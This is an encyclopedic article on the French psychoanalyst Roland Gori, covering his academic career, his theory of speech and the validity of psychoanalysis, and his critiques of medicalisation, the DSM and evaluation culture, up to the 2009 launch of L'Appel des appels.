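# Roland Gori: psychoanalyst, Aix-Marseille professor and critic of technocratic governance

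## Who is Roland Gori, and how did he become a psychoanalyst and professor?

Roland Gori is a French psychoanalyst and a retired professor of clinical psychopathology at Aix-Marseille University. For much of his career he wrote for colleagues about what happens when a patient speaks and what makes a psychoanalytic claim valid. The wider French public knows him for L'Appel des appels (the "call of calls"), which he and Stefan Chedri launched in 2009. It is a movement of professionals against management reforms in care, teaching, research, justice and culture. SNESUP's *Entretien avec Roland Gori*, an interview for a union of university teachers, introduces him by both his professorship and the movement. By his own count in 2022, a filmed lecture on "impostors" at the Nantes medical faculty had drawn 1.7 million views, and his joke about a shepherd and an expert had drawn 4.5 million.

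Clinical psychopathology is the study of mental suffering through work with individual patients, and French universities teach it as part of psychology. Gori's version is based on psychoanalysis, the treatment and theory of mind that Sigmund Freud founded. The patient talks as freely as possible, and the analyst listens for wishes and conflicts the patient is unaware of. In what analysts call transference, the patient unconsciously redirects feelings and expectations from earlier relationships onto the analyst.

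Gori thinks transference sets the limits of psychoanalysis. He told Branchereau (2014), in *L'avenir de la psychanalyse*, that psychoanalysis is first of all a method, and that neither a vocabulary nor a couch and an armchair is enough to make it. An analyst can say very little about a symptom until the patient has brought it into the sessions, where it changes form and becomes something addressed to the analyst. By that standard, a psychoanalyst who explains a political crisis on television isn't doing psychoanalysis, which creates a difficulty for Gori because he later became a public essayist.

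### Châteauroux and the 1969 thesis

Most of the early chronology relies on Gori's own account, chiefly an October 2022 interview with the medical journal Pratiques. He said he chose psychology because it combined history, sociology, philosophy and biology. At first he did best on the biological side and was passionate about neuroanatomy and neurophysiology. The professor in charge directed him to Paris to look for a grant for research in experimental psychology and the neurobiology of behaviour.

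Gori took a diploma in clinical and pathological psychology instead. He gave recruitment tests, which bored him, then went to a psychotherapy centre at Châteauroux, in central France, to train nursing staff with no experience of psychiatry. When no junior doctor was available, he admitted the patients himself and diagnosed each as neurotic, perverse or psychopathic. The patients then came back to see him. He recalled that the diagnosis greatly interested the staff but did nothing at all for the patient.

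He has also remembered the diagnostic work of those years more warmly. He told Branchereau that clinicians used to ask whether a very sad patient's sadness followed a loss, belonged to a neurosis, formed part of a manic-depressive course or amounted to melancholia. He complained that depression is now whatever an antidepressant cures. Both memories can be true, since a precise diagnosis may inform the clinician without helping the patient, but each also suits the argument he was making when he recounted it.

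Unsettled by Châteauroux, he took up group dynamics and psychodrama (a therapy in which patients act out scenes), and enrolled for a doctorate with Didier Anzieu, a psychoanalyst who was then among the most powerful professors of psychology in France. The thesis, dated 1969, tested whether linguistic criteria are valid in clinical psychology. Gori collected alcoholic patients' spontaneous talk in groups and their answers to tests, and analysed both as a linguist would. He has described his first research as a nearly scientistic "cluster" analysis that searched for links between markers in the patients' language and psychological processes. Anzieu told him that he had not lost a crumb of sound from his patients and had not listened to them at all. Gori was already in analysis, and the remark shook him. With the thesis and two books to his name, he became an assistant at the University of Provence,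 which merged into Aix-Marseille University in 2012.

### Conduct or speech

The dispute over whether psychologists should measure people or listen to them was already old by 1969, and French universities had never settled it. Gori recounted its history in a July 2002 conversation with a Brazilian colleague and friend, published as Pereira (2004), *Entrevista do professor Roland Gori para o professor Mário Eduardo Costa Pereira*.

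Gori's account starts with Daniel Lagache, a physician and philosopher who gave a lecture on the unity of psychology in 1947, the year French universities created a degree in the subject. Lagache wanted experimental and clinical psychology to remain one discipline. Experimenters studied behaviour and clinicians studied what happens between two people, so he proposed "conduct" as an object of study broad enough to cover both. He placed psychoanalysis within clinical psychology, as the form that specialises in transference. Gori thinks this scheme contradicts itself, because in the same text Lagache denied clinical psychologists the right to practise psychoanalysis in the strict sense. He speaks of Lagache's political and epistemological "duplicity".

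Jacques Lacan took the opposite view in the early 1950s. Commenting on Freud's case of Dora, a young woman with hysterical symptoms, he held that analysts should attend to speech and language, which they miss if they observe and objectify conduct. If Lacan is right, psychoanalysis is closest to philosophy, linguistics and anthropology, and there is no particular reason to house it in a psychology department. The two men nevertheless became allies for a time and founded a new psychoanalytic society. After they separated, Lagache belonged to the Association psychanalytique de France and Lacan to the École freudienne. Gori sees the outline of this break in what they wrote before they became allies.

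Lacan despised psychology as a science, yet his school admitted psychologists when the oldest Paris psychoanalytic society was still reluctant to. A whole cohort of clinical psychologists joined, and Gori says they spoke very badly of the discipline they had come from.

In a 1979 article that Gori quotes with approval, Anzieu, whom Gori calls "my master", explained why psychology and psychoanalysis came together in France. He described something like an exchange of services. Psychologists were fighting for independence from doctors and philosophers, and psychoanalysis gave them a theory and an example of how to practise. In return, psychology brought psychoanalysis into a country that had long been indifferent to it. When psychologists seeking this independence began to claim the title "clinical psychologist", around 1967, psychiatrists objected that only a doctor could be a clinician.

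Gori places himself in the generation that studied between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s and moved from psychology to psychoanalysis. These students began as psychologists who gave tests, then moved on to interviews and later to psychotherapy. Many ended up as analysts because psychoanalysis was considered the ideal form of psychotherapy. His own path closely fits this pattern. In 1983 he edited an issue of the journal *Connexions* on the resulting overlap between the two fields, which he and his colleague Claude Miollan called a "disquieting familiarity". By 2002 he thought that psychologists had idealised psychoanalysis and had suffered badly for it.

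### Montpellier, Marseille and the return to Provence

At Provence, Gori worked on social psychology with René Kaës, a specialist in groups. He also wrote a second, larger thesis, the *thèse d'État*, under Jean Maisonneuve and Anzieu, which Dunod published in 1978 as *Le Corps et le signe dans l'acte de parole*. The book treats speaking as an act of the body and its drives as much as a use of the code of language, so it is in part an answer to Anzieu's reproach.

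A *thèse d'État* qualified its holder for a professorship, and Gori left for the University of Montpellier. He gives no year, but the order of events suggests the late 1970s or soon after. At Montpellier he worked with Lacanians whom he found fairly open. He also had several supervisions, in which an analyst discusses cases with a senior colleague. The most important was with Robert Pujol, of the Association psychanalytique de France, to whom he says he owes "an experience of rigour and freedom".

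Gori worked among Lacan's followers but took his most important supervision from the other camp, and both influenced his writing. In *La passion du dire*, Rajaa Stitou (2010) traces how he began with Anzieu's interest in the erotic side of speech, then took in Lacan's thesis that words shape the subject, along with the work of the analyst Conrad Stein. Stitou, who taught at Montpellier, is an admirer of Gori, but they agree on the sources of his ideas. The speaker's note to his Collège de France talk, *The emergence of psychoanalysis*, lists him as a member of Espace analytique, a society of Lacanian descent.

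While he taught at Montpellier, Gori held consultations in Marseille, in the hospital service of Professor Poinso, with whom he had written a dictionary of clinical psychopathology. He also created an interregional centre for research in psychopathology, which he says was new in involving both medicine and psychology. He ran a doctoral programme for trainee psychiatrists and qualified clinical psychologists that was also partly open to social workers. His own account is the only source for the consultations and the programme, but the centre also appears in CNCS's library catalogue entry for *Cliniques méditerranéennes*, which lists the Centre interrégional de recherches en psychopathologie clinique, at Aix-en-Provence, as the body behind the journal. This is Gori's firmest institutional tie to the journal, though it does not make him its editor.

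He also doesn't say in his account what year he returned to Provence. He was certainly there by 2000, when the psychoanalyst Gérard Pommier defended a doctorate under his direction. The talk with Pereira followed a month of doctoral teaching at the same university.

### The fight for a place in the university

In 1985 Gori joined Anzieu, Jean Guillaumin, Jacques Gagey and Pierre Fédida in a campaign to give clinical psychology and psychopathology their own section in the Conseil national des universités (CNU), the national body that oversees academic careers. Each CNU section judges the candidates in one discipline, so a separate section would have let clinicians assess clinicians. Without one, psychologists who did not accept the clinical method kept a say in who became a professor. The campaign collapsed within about a year.

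Gori gave Pereira three reasons. First, he said, the clinicians lacked political maturity and kept splitting, with Lacanians against the rest. Some even preferred an alliance with "barbarians" to living alongside analysts from another group. He attributed this infighting, half seriously, to masochism and the death drive. Second, analysts question whatever looks obvious, a habit that helps them in the consulting room but hinders them in committees. Third, he alleged that people from the south-west had used their regional ties to lobby a minister from there, with help from the psychological establishment.

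Gori is most believable where he blames his own side. He names no one when he alleges lobbying, and he gives only one side's version. An opponent could have defended a single section for psychology with Lagache's own argument that the discipline is stronger undivided, and Gori does not answer this argument when he explains the defeat.

A worse blow came in 1992, when experts appointed by the ministry condemned a number of programmes for the DEA, the research diploma that led to a doctorate. Gori lost his programme, as did Kaës and Jean Laplanche, a leading analyst in Paris. Gori mainly blamed people who were neither experimenters nor clinicians, and compared them to the carpetbaggers who moved into the defeated American South.

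The insult rests on an argument about what "clinical" means. Gori takes it from the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who observed in 1956 that experimental psychology could base itself on a method, whereas clinical psychology could more easily claim a special object of study. But cognitive therapists and health psychologists can also study an object such as mental suffering, using their own tools. Psychoanalysis had given clinicians a method, and once "clinical" came to name a field instead, they lost their claim to the word. Gori says the label "clinical psychology" protected psychoanalysts in the university in the 1970s, but by the 2000s it protected their competitors. This argument explains why he cared so much about a committee, though it leaves open whether the newcomers' methods helped patients more or less than his did. His tone toward them has varied a good deal. Around 2002 he was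 calling his opponents "genetically modified pseudo-clinicians", but in 2022 he had nothing against research on cognitive-behavioural therapy and wanted a "biodiversity" of knowledge.

The clinicians' next attempt at unity went better. In 2000 Gori and Fédida founded an interuniversity seminar on psychopathology and psychoanalysis, now known as the SIUEERPP, with the help of André Sirota and Mareike Wolf-Fédida. Fédida had the standing for this because he had presided over the Association psychanalytique de France from 1988 to 1990, directed his own laboratory at the University of Paris 7, and was on good terms with Lacanians. He had also studied philosophy and psychology and trained with the Swiss psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger. Gori knew him well from the CNU, where they had assessed candidates together. In *Para Pierre Fédida, meu amigo*, a tribute written after Fédida's death in November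 2002, Gori (2003) counted about a hundred members of the seminar, all university teachers and researchers.

Abelhauser and Ciccone (2021), in *Intervention au titre du SIUEERPP*, confirm the outline. About fifteen academics set up the association around Fédida and Gori to defend the place of psychoanalysis in the university, and by 2021 it had between 200 and 300 members. Alain Abelhauser, then its president, belonged to L'Appel des appels and had edited a book with Gori, so he is sympathetic to Gori, but he had little reason to invent a membership figure. Members come from every psychoanalytic school, which he believed to be unique in France. Even so, Gori told Pereira in 2002 that the old question of Lacanians and non-Lacanians had already come up again inside the seminar. Gori stayed connected with the seminar, and the programme for a doctoral day in Lyon, issued under its older acronym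 (SIUERPP, 2023), lists him on the scientific committee.

Gori told Pratiques that, between about 2003 and 2005, he concluded that the psychoanalysts were losing anyway. He now thought this was because neoliberal society no longer needed them, rather than because of their quarrels or weaknesses in their research. This claim is much broader than the one he had made to Pereira, and more comfortable for his own side.

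### Retirement

Gori finished his career in the *classe exceptionnelle*, the top grade of French professors. He says the rank freed him because he had little left to risk and could stop producing articles for promotions and laboratory accreditations. He had retired by autumn 2014, when Branchereau introduced him as *professeur émérite*. Pratiques called him *professeur honoraire* in October 2022. French universities grant emeritus status for a fixed term, during which a retired professor can continue supervising research, while the honorary title has no end date. Gori was probably emeritus first and the status lapsed before autumn 2022, though journals are often careless with such titles.

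He has kept publishing. According to the contents lists in Cairn.info's *Cliniques méditerranéennes* (2025), he published an article on biopolitics and algorithms in 2024. In 2025 he co-signed the foreword to an issue on psychoanalysis and the Mediterranean, which also included a review of his new book, *Dé-civilisation*.

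## What did he contribute to psychoanalytic theory and clinical practice?

Gori's theory begins with a weakness in his own early research. He told Branchereau that he fairly soon saw the cluster analysis of patients' speech as a dead end, or at least a relative one. A count may show that a patient hardly ever says "I", but not whom he is talking to or what he wants from them.

### Speech between the body and the code

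Gori set out his alternative in a 1977 chapter, "Entre cri et langage" ("Between cry and language"), and in his 1978 book. A baby's cry comes from the body and follows no grammar, while a language is a code that existed before any of its speakers. Gori places the act of speech between the two and calls it a "potentially intermediate" formation, a phrase Stitou quotes. Speakers have to use shared words, but they do so with their own voice, body and wishes.

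Gori compared speech to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. One face looks back towards a personal truth that repression has buried in the bodily life of childhood. The other turns truth into something that has value for other people, and the speaker loses part of it in the exchange.

This idea differs from J. L. Austin's "speech act", which is something a person does by saying the right words in the right circumstances, such as making a promise. Gori is interested in what gets into speech alongside the message or the promise. Stitou writes that anyone who looks only at the informative or performative side of language will see this as a misfire. Gori told Pratiques more bluntly that speech hits people in the face, gets hysterics pregnant (presumably an allusion to hysterical pregnancy), fixes the thoughts of obsessional patients and builds walls of sound for phobic ones. These are slogans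 more than findings, but they explain why a transcript wasn't enough for him.

Gori's three main sources were Anzieu, Lacan and Conrad Stein. Anzieu's work led him to ask what pleasure people get from speaking. Gori thought that speech attracts the partial drives (sexual drives tied to one part of the body, such as the mouth) and that people also use it to build an ideal image of themselves. From Lacan he took the primacy of the signifier, meaning the word as a sound or form, apart from what it means. On this view, the words people grew up among have already shaped what they can think and want, so they don't first have thoughts and then choose words for them. From Stein he took the idea of the session as a spoken dream. A dream consists of images, sounds and sensations before the dreamer puts it into words, and Gori wants analysts to listen to a patient's complaint too as an account of something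 that was not originally verbal.

Gori borrowed the term catachresis from linguistics, where it means diverting a word to a new use, usually because the language has no word for the thing, as when English speakers talk about the "leg" of a table. Stitou says that Gori uses it to account for transference and for the incompleteness of language, which allows words to keep acquiring new meanings. The parallel with transference seems to be that a patient has feelings with no proper place in the present, and can express them by treating the analyst as someone else, such as a father. In 2003 Gori and Yves Clot published a book on the subject, *Catachrèse: éloge du détournement* ("in praise of diversion").

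Gori's favourite example of this process failing is Louis Wolfson, a man diagnosed with schizophrenia who called himself a "student of languages". Wolfson could not bear English, his mother's language, or her voice. He studied German, French, Russian and Hebrew, and broke up English words to replace them with foreign ones. When his mother was out, he ate ravenously and tried not to read the English labels on the tins. Gori wrote about him in 1972 and several more times up to 2000. Stitou explains that Wolfson's mother tongue had never become separate from his mother's body, so he could only destroy its words, where a poet might have diverted them. Gori also suggested that Wolfson's labour was the "archaeology" of scientific discourse. Scientists also try to strip words of ambiguity, but the comparison rests on one extraordinary man and is hard to treat as more than a suggestive image.

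### The argument about validity

By the 1990s French psychoanalysis had lost much of the prestige it had enjoyed in the 1960s and 1970s. Gori wanted to know whether scientific discoveries justified this, and under what conditions an analyst's claims are valid at all. Gori (2008), in *La preuve par la parole*, an enlarged edition of a book from 1996, traces the validity of psychoanalysis to the special kind of conversation that takes place in a session. Putting together what he told Branchereau and Pereira, the argument runs roughly as follows:

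1. Psychoanalysis is first of all a method. Neither an interest in mental suffering nor a Freudian vocabulary makes anyone an analyst.
2. A symptom is an appeal to somebody. Gori follows Lacan here, and rejects the view of a symptom as simply a deficit. Since the listener has a part in producing the symptom, it can change when the listener changes.
3. In analysis the patient brings the symptom into a relationship with one particular listener. Sándor Ferenczi, a Hungarian colleague of Freud's, described "transitory symptoms" that come and go during a session or a treatment. Gori makes it almost a rule of method that whatever the patient lives through during the analysis, even between sessions, is addressed to the analyst.
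4. An analyst can therefore interpret a symptom only after the patient has replayed it in the transference. Even then the analyst does not hand over a meaning. The patient already has the knowledge, unconsciously, and the analyst helps the patient to hear it.
5. A society is not in analysis. When analysts explain a law or a revolt with concepts from the consulting room, they have left behind the conditions that made those concepts reliable.

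Gori accepts that this limit greatly reduces the field of psychoanalysis. He applied it to colleagues who joined the French debate on same-sex marriage and, in his view, tried to turn psychoanalysis into a guide to good morals. Others in the profession share the worry. Lo Monte (2025), reviewing a book by Visentini, reports that Visentini considers "applied psychoanalysis" a frequent drift, in which analysts use their theoretical assumptions as a ready-made key to interpretation.

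A rule that stops analysts from speaking about the world is weak because it also makes their claims hard for outsiders to check. Their data arise in sessions between two people and are hard to reproduce. An analyst who expects to hear about a hostile father may encourage the patient to talk about one, without either of them noticing, and then take the talk as confirmation.

Alain Blanchet proposed a remedy in the *Journal des psychologues*, which Gori summarised for Pereira with some contempt. Blanchet separated clinical research from research *in* clinical settings. In his view, clinicians form intuitions by reflecting on their practice, but these are subjective and hard to communicate. Researchers should then test them with planned studies, which might use brain imaging, psychometric tests, epidemiology or a systematic analysis of what patients say.

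Gori called this propaganda. He said that it would reduce practitioners to assistants who supply researchers with raw material, and that Blanchet mistook psychoanalysis for introspection and had no idea what transference was. His better argument was that a research protocol creates its own setting, so it no longer measures what happened in the session. If a symptom depends on whom it is addressed to, a questionnaire will produce a different symptom.

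To show that this is no disgrace, he quoted the saying that chemistry creates its object, which he credited to Lavoisier, though it is usually attributed to the nineteenth-century chemist Marcellin Berthelot. Chemists bring certain elements of nature into an apparatus, take them apart and recombine them, rather than studying nature at large. Freud had already compared analysis to chemistry, and Gori describes the treatment as a nearly experimental laboratory whose data are, in a way, artefacts. He told Pereira that the same holds for quantum physics, where the observer interacts with the particles, and for Saussure's linguistics, where the point of view creates the object.

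This is a good answer to the complaint that analytic data are artificial, but it doesn't address the problem of checking them. A second analyst can't take over a patient's transference the way a second chemist can rebuild an apparatus to check a result, because by Gori's own account the symptom would change with the listener. The argument also doesn't apply equally to everything analysts claim. It may protect a claim about what a symptom means to a patient, but an outsider can study, without entering the session, whether patients get better.

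Gori also had a more personal reason for distrusting such research. He told Pratiques that he had been through the same thing as the colleagues who wanted to make clinical psychology scientific, and knew that it was bound to fail where care is concerned. A disappointing thesis from 1969 is weak evidence for such a general claim. He also told Branchereau that no major scientific event explained the discredit of psychoanalysis, but he didn't consider that people might have lost confidence in it because tests were missing, even without a rival discovery.

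### Scientific ideology and the passion of ignorance

Gori holds other sciences to the rule he made for psychoanalysis. He takes Canguilhem's term "scientific ideology" to mean stretching partial findings from one field into an explanation of the world. Research has shown that the hormone oxytocin plays a role in bringing animals together, but that doesn't mean it explains human society. Some depressed patients have an unusual difference between their day and night temperatures, but it doesn't follow that all depression is a hormonal disorder. Psychoanalysts overreached in the same way when they explained the revolt of May 1968 as a rebellion against the father. Gori thinks analysts are partly to blame for their own discredit, because they enjoyed being asked for such explanations.

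Gori told Pratiques that every science tends at some point to say more than it can prove, because people want it to explain their daily lives. Researchers then, he said, mistake a correlation for a cause, or a signal on a brain scan for the symptom itself.

Gori and Hoffmann (1999), in *La science au risque de la psychanalyse*, added an explanation based on language. In a passage quoted by Stitou, Gori says that scientific ideologies lead to an impasse when they "feign to forget" that all scientific communication has the structure of a narrative. Three years earlier, he had written that science excludes psychoanalysis less because of its method and theory than because analysts remind scientists that every science is born from dreams. That claim is much less convincing, because it attributes the critics' position to something they would rather not know, which no critic could disprove, and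 because Blanchet's objection was about method.

*Logique des passions* (2002) deals with what people would rather not know. The passions it covers are love, hate and ignorance. Gori describes passion as a state produced by the poetics of language and as a "malady" of language, which Stitou considers incurable because it is part of being human. When Pereira asked him what the book's idea of a passion of ignorance could contribute to the theory of knowledge, Gori replied that ignorance mattered more there than love or hate.

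Gori uses "ignorance" to describe people who actively want not to know how much they depend on words to find their way in the world, rather than people who lack information. They build a description, forget that they built it and take it for the world itself. Gori finds this in religious ideologies as well as scientistic ones. He claims that people need words to relate to the world and to themselves, not that nothing exists outside language. A scientific concept becomes useful when scientists narrow a word with many meanings to one. He says ideology probably begins when they forget this narrowing and let the word regain its other meanings. This account is more useful than the one about dreams because a reader can check whether a word changes meaning within a particular claim.

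### Marie-José Del Volgo and the illness narrative

Marie-José Del Volgo began working with Gori on the question of validity in the 1990s and became his regular co-author. She was also among the friends who helped launch L'Appel des appels. Stitou writes that she and Gori rethought how clinicians talk with patients who have physical complaints.

The main clinical idea she and Gori share is the illness narrative, or *roman de la maladie* ("novel of the illness"). Gori explained it to Branchereau with the case of someone who learns that they have cancer. Whatever procedure the hospital designs for breaking the news, the patient will still need help to make sense of what has happened. Patients do this by composing a story that gives the illness a meaning. Gori cites Canguilhem's view that illness is a drama in someone's life before it is the limitation of a physical function, and he thinks that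 ignoring the patient's need for a story adds cruelty to the suffering. But he insists that the meaning need not have any connection with the cause of the disease.

Gori's example is asthma. A doctor can diagnose it by medical and biological criteria, and nothing the patient says on the couch will change that diagnosis. But an attack also comes at a certain moment, perhaps in the middle of a session, and takes on a meaning for the person who has it. Gori says that asthma as medicine constructs it and asthma as an event in someone's life belong to different registers, with different methods. The analyst therefore learns nothing about what is wrong with the patient's lungs from hearing what an attack means to the patient, and the doctor's diagnosis doesn't make the patient's story redundant.

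This separation is probably Gori's most usable contribution to practice, since it lets an analyst work on a hospital ward without competing with the doctors. But it is less clean than he makes it sound. For example, strong emotion can set off an attack in someone who already has asthma. Doctors can address why the person has the disease, and the patient can address what the attack means to them, but explaining why it came on at that moment may require both.

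Gori does not want to return to an older kind of medicine. He told Pereira that medical progress is considerable and necessary, but has left doctors without the means to deal with what patients ask for. Drawing on his experience in genetics, cancer, palliative and children's wards, he told Branchereau that the better equipped clinicians are scientifically, the more they want somebody else to deal with what their science does not address. This is his impression, and staff on the wards that invited an analyst presumably already saw a use for one.

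The work also poses a problem for his theory. If analysts can interpret a symptom only once the patient has replayed it in the transference, it isn't obvious what they can interpret at the bedside of someone who has never asked for an analysis. Gori told Pereira that the further analysts move from the couch, the more strictly they must keep to their method, or their work will become general psychologising. He gave no detailed procedure for this, but the illness narrative suggests a modest version, in which the analyst helps the patient tell the story without making claims about its hidden cause.

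Stitou divides Gori's work into two stages, the first concerned with the validity of psychoanalysis and the second with politics and culture, and sees language as his guide in both. In his own account to Branchereau, Gori separates the early work on speech, the studies of hysteria and passion, and the inquiry into validity. Stitou's division is still helpful, but the illness narrative does not fit neatly into either stage. She discusses it with the psychoanalytic work of the first, yet says it matters because of the pressure on medicine to become more technical and more economic, which is the subject of the second.

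## How did a clinician become a public critic of health policy and evaluation?

Gori turned to politics while trying to explain why psychoanalysis had lost its standing in France. He found no scientific reason for the loss, so he began to ask how a society uses knowledge, as well as whether the knowledge is sound. He concluded that French society had come to prefer other descriptions of people, which were more useful for managing them.

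He took the method for this from Michel Foucault, a philosopher and historian who had learned much from Canguilhem. In an interview with Pratiques (2012), Gori said that religion was losing its power to justify authority towards the end of the eighteenth century, and rulers turned to the sciences, above all medicine. Doctors began telling whole populations how to behave to stay well, so a political instruction could pass for health advice. In the nineteenth century psychiatrists entered the courts, where, in Foucault's phrase, they showed how a criminal resembled his crime before he had committed it.

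Gori thinks societies still choose their sciences in this way. He told Branchereau that it is easier to look for the cause of a child's hyperactivity in a gene than in overstimulation by screens or in weakened family ties, because a genetic explanation clears society of responsibility for its part in the symptom. His claim is about which findings a society promotes. He doesn't regard the findings themselves as social inventions, and he praises behavioural genetics highly.

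That is plausible, but it can't settle the question he started from, because a finding may suit a government and also be true. The argument applies equally to psychoanalysis, which by Gori's own account owed some of its earlier success to fashion. Psychoanalysis may also have been replaced for more ordinary reasons. *Prozac notion* (Borch-Jacobsen, 2002) reviews a book by Philippe Pignarre, who argued that the new antidepressants worked no better than the old ones but had few side effects, so family doctors prescribed them readily and patients asked for more. Some patients may choose tablets over years of analysis simply because they are quicker and cheaper.

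### Medicalisation and the word "totalitarian"

Gori worked out his position in three books. *La Santé totalitaire* (2005), written with Del Volgo, is about what its subtitle calls the medicalisation of existence, the extension of medical categories and norms to ordinary conduct and unhappiness. *L'Empire des coachs* (2006), written with Pierre Le Coz, treats coaching as a new form of social control. In *Exilés de l'intime* (2008), he and Del Volgo argued that medicine and psychiatry now serve an economic order in which people must run their own lives like small businesses. Stitou links the last two books, writing that the new mental health policy aims to turn carers into "super-coaches" who make patients perform again as fast as possible without any work on what troubles them.

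The main philosophical argument concerns the word "norm", which can mean either an average or a standard that people ought to meet. In *Chaque société a la psychopathologie qu'elle mérite*, Gori and Del Volgo (2011) take this distinction from Canguilhem. An anomaly is a departure from the average, and not every anomaly is an illness. Some people's internal organs, for example, are a mirror image of the usual arrangement, which is very rare but need not harm them. Averages aren't neutral either, because they depend on how a society lets its members live as well as on biology. The average French man lived 39 years in 1865, 52 in 1920 and 73 in 2000. A clinician who treats unusual behaviour as a disorder only because it is unusual has therefore mistaken a value judgement for a measurement.

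Gori's argument is good, but it doesn't need the word "totalitarian". He told Branchereau that the French live in totalitarian "cultural forms" that dictate how they must exist, though no longer under totalitarian political power, as people did under Stalinism, fascism and Nazism. One of his examples is a care home that plans residents' meals from their fat index and an analysis of their stools. He accepts such measures as temporary exceptions but thinks they would be monstrous as a rule.

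That definition makes almost any strict moral code totalitarian, including the religious ones that medicine supposedly replaced. Hannah Arendt, whose 1951 book on totalitarianism did much to fix the word's meaning, reserved it for regimes that ruled by terror. French patients can ignore health advice, and Gori attacked the system for years while a professor at a state university. He could reply, with Foucault, that the absence of terror proves little because modern power mostly works by shaping what people want for themselves, but the word "normalising" would cover that. "Totalitarian" adds an association with Nazism, whose leaders did claim to be applying biology. That history shows what a dictatorship can do with medicine, but it isn't evidence that health policy leads to dictatorship. Gori and Del Volgo were more careful in 2011, when they wrote of the "spectre" of a totalitarian health.

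### The DSM and two statistics

Gori's main example is the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of diagnoses. Since its third edition, published in 1980, it has defined disorders mostly by their symptoms and left causes aside. In the fourth edition, a depressive episode requires at least five of nine listed symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, nearly every day for two weeks. Gori complains that this has produced the first psychiatry able to function without psychopathology, in which clinicians can regulate a patient's conduct without asking what it means to the patient.

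People with no stake in psychoanalysis share part of this worry. Morin (2010), in *Mesurer statistiquement la dépression*, a working paper from the French health ministry, observes that under such a system people can diagnose or count depression without knowing what it is. He also quotes psychiatrists who compare depression to fever, which has many causes and is not a disease in itself.

Gori is less convincing when he explains why the DSM succeeded. He told Pratiques that American culture welcomed the third edition because of a moral revolution in which the market replaced older religions. He leaves out a problem within psychiatry, where clinicians had been giving the same patient different diagnoses and shared criteria were meant to help them agree.

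Some of his details are also inaccurate. He dates the removal of homosexuality from the manual to 1980, whereas Morin gives 1973. Gori and Del Volgo count about a hundred diagnoses in 1952 and 392 in 1990, a fourfold rise. Morin counts 60 in the first edition and 410 in the fourth, a larger increase that would support their argument more strongly. Neither count measures how many more people receive a diagnosis, since an editor can add categories by dividing old ones.

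The number Gori repeats most often is that depression diagnoses in France rose sevenfold between 1979 and 1996. He and Del Volgo printed it in 2011 without a source, though they cite Pignarre's book nearby. Three similar figures are in circulation:

| Source | What rose about sevenfold in France | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gori, to Branchereau | Diagnoses of depression | 1979–1996 |
| Borch-Jacobsen | Consultations leading to an antidepressant prescription | 1970–1996 |
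| Amar and Balsan | Antidepressant sales, in constant euros | 1980–2001 |

The sales figure comes from Amar and Balsan (2004), also writing for the health ministry. Gori's figure probably comes from the one about consultations, with a different starting year and "diagnoses" in place of prescriptions. Neither prescriptions nor sales measure diagnoses, because doctors also prescribe antidepressants for anxiety and other complaints, and sales in euros can rise because newer drugs cost more. The figures clearly show a large increase, but Gori's is not reliable enough to quote as a count of diagnoses.

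He still draws a careful conclusion from it. He told Branchereau that the rise meant only that doctors, often general practitioners, diagnosed depression more often and that society tolerated low moods less, not that seven times as many people were depressed. Morin suggests that a higher figure may partly reflect people's greater ability to recognise their suffering and so get it treated. The two readings lead to opposite policies. Christophe Léon and colleagues at the national public health agency conclude from high and rising rates of depression that France needs more prevention and care. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, reported an estimate that only 21% of patients received adequate treatment, defined as at least six months of either antidepressants or psychotherapy. It also reported Xavier Briffault's doubt that surveys done mostly by telephone can diagnose anyone. Overdiagnosis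 and undertreatment can coexist if people with mild troubles get antidepressants while severe cases, which Gori rarely discusses, go without help.

His other piece of evidence is a Swiss and German study of hyperactivity. He told Branchereau that 1,000 doctors and psychotherapists were given four cases of restless children, only one of which met the strict criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and that they overdiagnosed it. He was almost certainly describing the study that Katrin Bruchmüller of the University of Basel published in 2012 with Jürgen Margraf and Silvia Schneider of Bochum. According to the press release carried by idw, a German science news service, the researchers approached 1,000 psychotherapists and psychiatrists across Germany, and 473 took part. Each received only one of the four written cases. Three of the cases did not meet the criteria, and each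 case had one version with a boy's name and one with a girl's.

The 2017 review *Overdiagnosis of mental disorders in children and adolescents (in developed countries)* reports that 16.7% of the therapists diagnosed ADHD where the criteria ruled it out. They made this mistake substantially more often with boys. The reviewers found no other study whose design could prove overdiagnosis, because in the others it was unclear whether clinicians had wrongly diagnosed more children than they had missed. Gori therefore picked the best evidence available, although more than half of those approached did not answer, and those who did were assessing written cases rather than children in person.

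However, the study hardly supports his complaint about the DSM. The researchers counted a diagnosis as wrong when it departed from the official criteria, and they blamed clinicians for not following those criteria. If they are right, the remedy for this kind of overdiagnosis is to apply the manual more strictly. Gori could answer that the criteria are too broad, but he would need different evidence for that.

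### From books to campaigns

Proposals to screen small children turned the argument into a public fight. In June 2003 the French Academy of Medicine adopted a report that made early detection of developmental problems a priority, starting in nursery school. In 2005 INSERM, the national institute for medical research, published a report on conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently fight, lie or break rules. The report recommended looking for signs of the disorder at about age three. The government was preparing a law against delinquency at the time. Child psychiatrists, psychologists and others responded with a petition, *Pas de zéro de conduite pour les enfants de 3 ans* ("no zero for conduct for three-year-olds"), which gathered close to 200,000 signatures. Parliament passed the delinquency law in 2007 without the screening.

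Gori was one of many critics of the plans. He and Del Volgo objected that such a label can become self-fulfilling if adults begin to treat a difficult child as a future offender. They also objected that the plans enlisted parents and teachers to watch children, in a system that separated detection from care. The second objection is more practical, since early detection may do good when a clinician is ready to help but does very little when the family only gets a label.

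Meanwhile, his books brought him invitations from outside his profession. He told Branchereau that paediatricians, dermatologists, speech therapists, teachers and even mathematicians all said they could no longer get the conditions they needed to do their work properly. He had also joined the psychiatrists and psychologists who protested against official talk of dangerous schizophrenics. At the end of 2008, he and Stefan Chedri, another psychoanalyst, issued L'Appel des appels, a text opposing reforms that turned these professions into instruments of an economic order.

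The first national meeting, on 31 January 2009, filled the Centquatre, an arts centre in Paris. Gori counted more than 1,200 people there, a similar number at Montreuil in March, and over 1,000 in Marseille. *Libération* put the appeal on its front page. People came mainly to testify about what was happening in their classrooms or wards. Gori disliked calling this "suffering at work" because he thought the phrase turned citizens into victims.

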